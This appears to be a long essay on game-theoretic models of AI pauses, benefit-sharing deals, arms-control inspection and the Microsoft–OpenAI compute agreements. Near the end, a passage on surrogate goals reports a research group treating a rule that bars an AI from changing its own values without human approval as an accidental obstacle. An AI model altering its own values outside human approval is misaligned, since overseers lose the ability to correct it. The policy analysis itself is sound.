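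A cap looks better, because the first units of insurance are worth the most. In the example with 90 and 10, an equal split requires the leader to hand over 40. Much smaller transfers still provide a good part of the benefit:

| Leader hands over | Final shares | Value to each rival beforehand | Part of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 10 | 40 | 0% |
| 4 | 86 and 14 | 42.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 80 and 20 | 45 | 50% |
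| 20 | 70 and 30 | 47.9 | 79% |
| 40 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 100% |

The rivals could therefore risk a quarter as much and keep half the gain. These figures assume that each party values a payoff at its square root, but any risk-averse party would value the first unit more than the last.

Enforcement is the other weak point. Even between individuals and companies, common-law courts often won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. For deals between states, Forethought suggests that the two states could grow in step so that neither could overwhelm the other, program AI systems to punish violations automatically, or jointly build a force to uphold the agreement. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but it considers deals between major powers both the most valuable and the hardest to achieve.

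A commenter on the shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful, pointing out that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. A cap also helps here, because a leader that owes less can be held to its promise with a smaller penalty. A leader that owes 40 will break its promise unless the penalty is at least 40, but a penalty of 10 is enough if it owes only 10.

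## How long an agreement to pause development can hold

If one of two rival countries cheats on an agreement to pause AI development, the other's main remedy is to start developing again, because it can't take the cheater to court. This helps only if it learns of the cheating early enough. A pause therefore depends on the response window, the time a country has to answer a breakout (a secret advance by the other side) before it loses its position.

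In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses a model of a leading country and a following one to calculate how long this window is and when it becomes too short to support a pause. The model's main timings come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's "Plan A", the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

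### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower improves by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests.

Write G for the gap when the leader halts, a for the amount of it that the follower's own research closes each month, and c for the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, with constant research speed:

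catch-up time = ln(1 + cG/a) / c

Suppose the follower is 100 units behind when the leader halts, and each month it advances by 3.4 units (a) plus 13.2% of the remaining gap (c). It starts at 16.6 units a month, and at that pace it would catch up in six months. But it slows as the gap shrinks, to 6 units a month when 20 units are left, so catching up takes 12 months.

A leader that pauses alone has only those 12 months. A mutual pause can last longer and remove more risk. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 7% with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the technology also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme continues anyway, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79%.

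During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles every year as a result. A secret programme that starts later has more compute, so it closes the same gap sooner:

| Month in which the follower breaks out | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
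| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Nobody would notice this power shift by comparing the two countries' models, since neither model has changed.

### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Whether the countries cheat depends on what they would gain. Gan assumes that each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and that they share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

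| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the other side doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the other side advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

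Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart, since restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0. If p is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p. Once p reaches about 32%, this is no more than the 2.5 a country gets by keeping to the pause, so monitoring can deter a breakout even when it is far from certain to detect one.

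In the model, inspectors find evidence of a breakout at random, at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they find nothing in a window of w months is e^(−mw). For a 32% chance of discovery, m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring, which comes to 0.86 at the start of the pause. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so both still come out ahead. But halving the window doubles the monitoring they need. The pause can therefore hold only if each country can pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating without spending more than the 1.5 it gains:

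27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5

Solving for w gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, after which the countries can no longer sustain the pause. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying for enough monitoring would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

A 32% chance of discovery also means that 68% of breakouts would succeed, which doesn't matter in the model because no country attempts one. A government that doubted its rival's rationality might insist on a 90% chance of discovery, which takes six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5.

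### What moves the date

Several changes to the agreement or its surroundings would move the date:

| Change | Catch-up time the pause needs (months) | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It can't start |
| Verified, matching safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
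| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

These results are for a planned pause of 36 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold throughout. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies.

Under the safety research term, the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. The same cut in the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and the countries can sustain more monitoring. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

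Of the inputs Gan varied, compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. A pause that also slowed data centre construction should therefore last longer, but both countries would lose the income the data centres could earn from ordinary customers.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the model supports without such changes.

### Near-equal rivals and the date of signing

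A follower that relies on its own research has a shorter catch-up time, because its progress doesn't fade as it gets close. Gan kept the follower six months behind and varied how much of its initial progress came from learning from the leader:

| Share of progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
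| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | It can't start |

Halving the cost of monitoring would rescue the last case, since the pause would then need a catch-up time of only 3.45 months.

If the countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so how long the pause can hold depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, the pause can't start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

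The same pause could therefore work if the countries sign while the follower is short of chips, but fail from the first day if they sign after it has built enough data centres. For the pause to work, a follower with no help from the leader's discoveries would have to be 4.9 months behind if it had a quarter of the leader's compute, and 11.6 months behind if it had the same amount.

This conflicts with the insurance examples, where rivals gain most by signing while they are equally likely to lead. Nearly equal countries have the most reason to want a deal, but they also have the least time to catch each other cheating. They might do better to reach an early agreement on how to share the gains, which doesn't depend on catching a breakout, and to start a pause only when they can monitor it cheaply.

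A clear lead also has the drawback of making a pause harder to sustain. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month in which a pause can be supported falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

Countries can also start a pause too early. In the scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a much higher risk than in the game. At that level of danger, the leader would rather stay paused than restart development if another country broke the agreement, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The threat can therefore sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and countries would need another reason to comply before month 6.1.

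### How much weight month 18.9 can bear

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. When Gan doubled the time AI takes to develop from its starting level to its final one, the last supportable month barely changed, from 18.9 to 19.1. But the payoffs are assumptions, and the timings are judgments made for a scenario. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. The leader's response to temptation is also partly assumed, because the model fixes the window for detecting a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the last supportable month falls to 12.4.

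The follower may gain nothing by overtaking the leader for a while. In the main scenario, a follower that breaks out on the first day and goes unanswered for 36 months passes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level first. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

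The model also evaluates each review date separately, so it doesn't show whether a country that expects the pause to fail in month 19 would start cheating in month 17. And even when monitoring is good enough for a pause to hold, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, since a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

### Could rival companies slow down without a treaty?

Companies could also restrain each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it usually becomes more likely the further ahead the firm gets. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

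Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it develops at top speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does. If both firms race, each gains 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in profit growth compared with pacing. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that races anyway, gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The outcome depends on how these figures compare with the danger from racing, measured as a constant rate of disaster:

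- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, because both would rather race.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Firms can support pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up.
- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't, since a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle case. If a firm can hide new models before releasing them, it can build a lead that its rival can't erase. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 per period and a constant danger of 0.9, pacing holds if firms can hide their models for up to about 0.61 periods. At a danger of 0.7, the limit is about 0.20. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the time models stay hidden, so the access Anthropic has granted may do more for an industry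 slowdown than for the safety of any one model.

Nothing in this model weakens the agreement over time. The firms' top speed is fixed, whereas in Gan's model it grows with every new data centre. But the starting position matters, because firms whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety will race even if they would have paced from a safer position. They would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up, and would still be exposed to disaster in the meantime. This favours agreeing early, before capabilities have moved far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe.

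### When a shared disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the human mind can. The first to deploy wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability p. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer the same loss D. Deployment costs I, and the runner-up wins nothing:

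payoff from deploying first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

payoff from coming second = −(1 − p)D

The loss from disaster is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A country prefers to deploy first whenever pV is greater than I.

If deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 100, the race to deploy begins once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If the prize is 60, for example, a country expects to lose 30 by deploying and 50 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If the disaster would cost each country 1,000, the top of the region rises to 1,020 but the race still begins at 20, so a worse disaster makes the race more harmful without making either country more cautious.

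The result depends heavily on the assumption that if a country holds back, its rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. If both countries in the example held back, each would lose nothing instead of 30 or 50. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work because it leaves these payoffs unchanged, but the equations don't include a monitored pause in which each side would restart if the other cheated. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice countries face before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Together, the two models suggest that fear of disaster can support an agreement before a race begins but may not stop a race already under way.

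In Tan's account, verifying early on that a rival is years from deployment lets a country take its time. Near the end, verifying that the rival is almost ready could push the country that is behind to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize, such as the Windfall Clause. In the example, the runner-up would need about 45% of the prize for the countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly. They would presumably agree on that share much more easily before they know who the runner-up will be.

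### Why rivals rarely let inspectors in

Gan counts monitoring as a financial expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring usually costs a trivial amount compared with weapons, and that the real obstacle is what inspectors learn. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal needs enough transparency to reveal cheating but not so much that it weakens the inspected country, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

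The political scientists find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without inspections. The naval limits of that period succeeded because spies could count large warships without inspectors.

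Inspectors who check what a data centre is training might learn how the leader builds its models or where its security is weak. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so inspections that leaked the leader's methods would presumably shorten it.

Outsiders can see large data centres, much as they can see battleships. If better algorithms eventually let a country train dangerous models on far fewer chips, inspectors would need to look much more closely to detect violations of the pause. That is a good reason to agree on limits while the most dangerous training still needs very large data centres.

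Domestic politics may matter as much as technology. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### The nuclear deals of 1946 and 1968

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

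The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons. It let those five keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

The Baruch Plan and the 1968 treaty differed in their terms as well as their dates, so comparing them doesn't show that the later date was better. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop developing nuclear weapons while it was behind, admit inspectors and trust its rival to disarm afterwards. The 1968 treaty didn't require the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their own arsenals. They mainly had to agree that other countries shouldn't acquire nuclear weapons, which suited them both. For AI, the comparison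 suggests that two leading powers may find it easier to keep others from reaching the frontier than to stop each other from advancing. It provides little evidence about whether the two powers could agree on a pause more easily early or late.

### Where the United States and China stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments are still far from a pause. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

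US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

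None of this limits development or lets either country detect a breakout. If the countries ever agree to a pause, the incident channel could still help them clear up a false alarm before one of them restarts development. Shared testing methods might help too, since the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an advance before either could accuse the other of making one.

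## Where models that assume a stable equilibrium fail

Rubinstein's formula and Gan's estimate of how long a pause can hold both describe equilibria. Such exact answers require assuming that many things are fixed, including who is bargaining and when the bargaining starts. At least six of these assumptions look doubtful for AI. Dropping them invalidates some results but barely changes others.

### A jump that happens only once

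A stationary model, in which every round looks the same, can include shocks as long as they are equally likely in every round. Powell describes Fearon's 2003 model of civil war, in which the government has the same small chance of being weak in each round. The rebels fight when the government is weak because it can't commit to honouring its concessions once it is strong again.

A stationary model can't represent a one-time jump in capability. Suppose a developer gets 30 out of 100 in each year's deal with a government, but will get 70 a year permanently once its AI systems can do most of its research. Someone who fitted a stationary model to the past deals would expect a long contract to give the developer 30 a year too. But if the jump has a 10% chance of happening each year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, yearly deals are worth as much to the developer as a permanent 49 a year, so it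 shouldn't accept less in a binding contract.

If the chance of a jump is 5%, the figure is 42, and if it is 20%, the figure is 56. The parties can't tell from past deals which probability is right, because the jump hasn't happened yet. The method behind the two-year contract still works, but the accuracy of its result depends on the parties' guess about that probability.

### The folk theorem

Rubinstein's model has only one equilibrium, in which the parties divide a single total and stop. A developer and a government that renew a testing agreement every year are in a different position, because each can reward or punish the other next year for what it does now. The folk theorem says that if the parties to a repeated game are patient enough, almost any division that gives each of them more than its lock-in payoff can be an equilibrium. (Game theorists knew this before anyone published it,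 hence the name.)

Suppose the developer can get 10 a year alone, the government can get 50, and together they can create 100. In any year, either side could gain an extra 20 by accepting the other's help and withholding its own, but the other would then never cooperate again. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, losing 1 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 9 today. Each side therefore keeps its promise if the agreement gives it at least about 2.2 a year more than it could get alone, so the developer's share could be between about 12 and 48 a year.

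Each of these divisions is stable once both sides expect it, but the model can't predict which one they will expect. Custom or the terms of a rival's contract might determine their expectations. Gan's monitored pause has a similar problem, because a mutual race remains an equilibrium. Heitzig (2026) notes in *Does the grand coalition form?* that repeated-game models typically predict little once the players are patient.

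Powell's condition for breakdown still applies despite this problem, because it implies that every equilibrium is wasteful. The limits on the developer's share are also informative, because swapping the two lock-in payoffs moves the range from 12–48 to 52–88.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

Several earlier results depend on working backwards from a known date, such as the year when a rising party stops growing stronger. Nobody knows when leverage in AI will stop shifting, so this kind of calculation has no firm date to start from.

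A known end date can also destroy an informal agreement. In the final year, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to comply the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both cheat from the first year.

An agreement is easier to sustain when its end date is uncertain. Heitzig counts the chance that negotiations collapse as part of δ, along with ordinary impatience. Suppose the developer gets 45 of the 100 a year and the government gets 55, which is only 5 more than the government could get alone. The government will keep its promise if δ is at least 0.8. If impatience alone would make δ 0.95, the agreement can hold as long as its chance of ending within a year is below about 16%.

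The parties therefore don't need a date, but they still need to estimate the risk. If a safety test raised their estimate from 10% to 20%, for instance by providing evidence that the developer would soon not need an agreement, the deal could fail before anyone's leverage had changed.

### Governments change and companies are sold

A promise enforced by future dealings also needs the same parties to remain in place. The Biden administration ordered developers in October 2023 to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A company can also be sold, and its new owner may compete with the supplier that gave it favourable terms.

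*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (De Figueiredo 2002) models how politicians behave when they expect this. Chance determines which of two parties holds office. In Powell's summary, a party gets a payoff of 1 in any period when only its own policy is in force, 0 when only its opponent's is, and a value in between, such as 0.6, when both are.

If the parties are equally likely to hold office and always overturn each other's policies, each gets 0.5 on average. If they leave both policies alone, each gets 0.6, and each can enforce this by threatening to retaliate when it returns to office. But if one party holds office only 20% of the time, its opponent gets 0.8 by overturning everything, so the opponent has no reason to show restraint and the weak party gets 0.2.

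When the weak party takes office, it can protect its policy with procedures that nobody can undo. If these procedures reduce the policy's value by a fifth, the party still gets at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is more than 0.2, so it entrenches the policy.

Other scholars had argued that politicians entrench their policies most when elections are hard to predict. In De Figueiredo's model, the opposite is true in political systems where few bodies can block a change, because evenly matched parties have the most reason to leave each other's policies in place. A governing party that rarely wins office might therefore write AI testing rules into a rigid law, while one that regularly alternates with its opponents could rely more on a voluntary agreement. The governing party's chance of returning to office may matter to a developer as much as its current strength.

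### The order in which several parties sign

With three or more parties, what each would get without a deal depends on which deals the others have already signed. Heitzig studies nested agreements, in which two countries might sign first and then make a wider agreement with a third. The members of each new agreement divide the surplus it creates compared with the situation just before it.

His main application is carbon markets, but the same structure could describe three governments paying for safety research that all of them can use. In one of his examples, three identical countries have equal bargaining power:

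| Agreements signed | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B only | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All three at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B first, then C joins | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| B and C first, then A joins | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

The final agreement creates the same total value in each case, but the country that joins last gets the most. It already benefits from the others' efforts, so it has less to gain from joining and can demand better terms. Each country would therefore like the other two to join first.

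Patience can make agreements less stable. Suppose A and B have signed an agreement and C now offers to join. A and B could accept and get 4 each per round, or cancel their agreement, get 2.5 each for one round, and then sign with C as equals for 4.5 each per round. If they expect C to agree to the new terms, they will cancel whenever their discount factor δ is above 0.75. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators could conclude agreements in seconds, so they would lose almost nothing by holding out.

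Heitzig proves that once all the parties have joined a single agreement, it lasts however patient they are. He also proves that three parties will eventually reach such an agreement under mild conditions. With four or more, nobody knows whether the parties could keep making and cancelling smaller deals forever, although he shows that they couldn't do so on a fixed schedule.

The proof that the full agreement lasts assumes that one member leaving ends the agreement for everyone. That may not hold for AI, because a country that left a pause on AI development might hope that the others would stay paused. Heitzig also calls his fixed bargaining weights "clearly unrealistic", since bargaining power depends partly on earlier deals. He worries more about the assumption that all the parties correctly foresee how the process will unfold.

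### Racing to make the first commitment

The models so far take the start of bargaining as given, but a party may be able to bind itself to a demand before talks begin. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that this can lead to a race to commit first. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

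Suppose two parties are dividing 100, each gets 10 without a deal, and either can bind itself to demand 60. If only one does, the other's best response is to accept 40. If neither does, each gets 50, and if both do, each gets 10.

A party that can make its commitment known first gets 60 for certain. If neither can see whether the other has committed, a party gains by committing only if it thinks the other is less than 25% likely to commit. In one equilibrium, each party commits 25% of the time and gets an average of 47.5, less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

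Kokotajlo adds that a commitment works if the other side learns about it before making its own, so being first isn't really a matter of clock time. Each party therefore wants to commit before it has thought very hard, although both would be better off if they learned more first. In his example, two AI systems separately resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each considers the other's demand unfair, and they go to war.

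Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. Human negotiators usually can't bind themselves so firmly, since a minister can back down and a company can replace its chief executive. The argument applies better to future AI agents that can rewrite their own instructions and prove they have done so.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) lets agents choose when to make commitments. Before bargaining starts, an agent can commit to limits on its later behaviour, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other agent's commitments. It might close a channel to show that an early threat can't influence it. Bargaining begins when each agent knows the procedure the other will follow.

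The procedures can be conditional. One agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, since they may misjudge each other's commitments. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly argues that even very capable agents could make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs. The model leaves out private information, reputations and the choices of the AI systems' developers, so it is better for finding ways that bargaining could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

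### Making a failed negotiation less costly

If an agent promised to drop its demand whenever it clashed with the other side's, the other side could exploit that promise by demanding more. The Center's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) instead studies changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with.

In one example, two AI systems disagree over what values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the influence and the other 80%, and the clash would lead the second to set off a doomsday device. Each could add a rule to its strategy that if the demands clash and the other side has the same rule, it will still fight for control but without using a doomsday device. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

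Another version is a surrogate goal, which the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI system starts to care about something harmless, such as a worthless file, as much as it cares about its owner's data centre. An extorter can then do just as well by threatening the file, and if the owner doesn't give in and the threat is carried out, the data centre is still running.

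The main difficulty is that making conflict less damaging can encourage higher demands. In the commitment example, suppose the parties agree to settle for 25 each if both demand 60. If their demands stayed the same, neither would be worse off. But a party now gains by committing whenever it thinks the other is less than 40% likely to commit. If both commit 40% of the time, each can expect 46, less than the 47.5 they expected when conflict was more damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

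A surrogate goal may have to come before any other commitment, partly because an AI system that sets its demands first, knowing that it will later stop caring about the real threat, has little reason to moderate them. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it still has something to lose when it sets its demands, so it has more reason to keep them moderate.

Developers could also rule out these schemes by accident. In the Center's example, a company forbids its AI system from changing the system's own values without human approval, so the system could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to ask. The Center thinks advanced AI systems would probably find such schemes without help, but that the stakes justify keeping the option open. This is all still theoretical, and some of the conditions under which both sides would want to take part remain unsettled.

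### What a model without time can show

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) leaves out timing. In its model, two countries each choose once between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that reduces both countries' payoffs by C. Pausing removes this danger but slows a country down.

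In the harshest version, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's system is safe. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a country that races against a paused rival turns an even chance of winning into 82%. The paper's formulas then give these outcomes:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses and follower races | Both pause |
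|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues ignore time, which lets them calculate exact thresholds and clearly answer the claim that racing always serves a country's interest. If the countries are equal and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good, each should pause even if the other races. The thresholds fall if losing the race matters less.

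Models that assume a stable equilibrium leave out most of what a negotiator would want to know about a pause. In them, a pause has no length, and neither country can detect cheating and restart. A mutual pause doesn't stop the contest, because one country still wins, with the same odds as before but safely. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a model with time, a country would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

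The model also can't show how countries would respond to a changing gap. If C is 2, equal countries could agree to pause, but both would race if the leader's chance of winning were 73%. At 88%, the leader would pause alone. Countries might act differently if they expected to move from one row of the table to another.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government summits that began in 2023. This is reasonable evidence that perceived C has risen, but the value of winning and the gap between the countries may also have changed over the same years.

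### What equilibrium models still get right

A defender of these models could reply that people should use them to predict which way the terms will move when something changes, not the exact terms. In the laboratory experiments on patience and on shifting power, students' behaviour mostly moved in the predicted direction, though not by the predicted amounts.

This defence is strongest when the change is large. In the repeated agreement, swapping the lock-in payoffs moved the developer's range of possible shares completely outside the old one. Suppose instead that the developer's lock-in payoff rises only from 10 to 20 and the government's falls from 50 to 40. The range moves from 12–48 to 22–58. The developer's share could then drop from 40 to 30 without contradicting the theory, because both figures lie in both ranges.

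Even the predicted direction of an effect can depend on the choice of model. Scholars disagreed about whether uncertain elections make politicians entrench their policies more or less, and in the moratorium model a bigger lead can make a mutual pause either harder or easier to sustain. A prediction about direction deserves more confidence when several models with different assumptions predict the same direction. They do predict that a large improvement in what a party can secure alone gets it better terms, at least when the parties negotiate after the improvement.

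## Compute agreements between companies: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their partnership several times while OpenAI's alternatives improved greatly. OpenAI was a small research lab at the time of their first deal in 2019, and investors valued it at $852 billion by the April 2026 version. If better alternatives bring better terms, each version should have favoured OpenAI more than the one before. Most of the exclusivity terms did, but Microsoft also gained some things it lacked at the start.

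### How the agreement changed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, OpenAI could run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft promised up to about $2 billion more in 2021 and about $10 billion in January 2023, based on the euro amounts in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI*. Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud after the 2023 investment. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the percentage.

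The exclusivity first loosened in January 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. But OpenAI could still sell its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, only on Azure.

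The October 2025 version took nearly a year of difficult talks. Microsoft backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. GeekWire describes Microsoft as trading its right of first refusal for these guaranteed sales.

OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) list the terms of the two most recent versions. The table puts them beside the earlier ones, with AGI standing for artificial general intelligence:

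| | 2019 and 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI gets compute | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Any supplier, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion more from Azure | Any supplier, with Azure as the primary cloud |
| Where OpenAI sells its models | Through Microsoft | API on Azure only | API on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
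| Microsoft's rights to the technology | Exclusive supplier to businesses | Use in its own products, through 2030 | Models and products through 2032, exclusive until AGI; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Models and products through 2032, not exclusive |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays a reported 20% | Each pays the other, through 2030 | Continues until AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |
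| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | It no longer affects the published terms |

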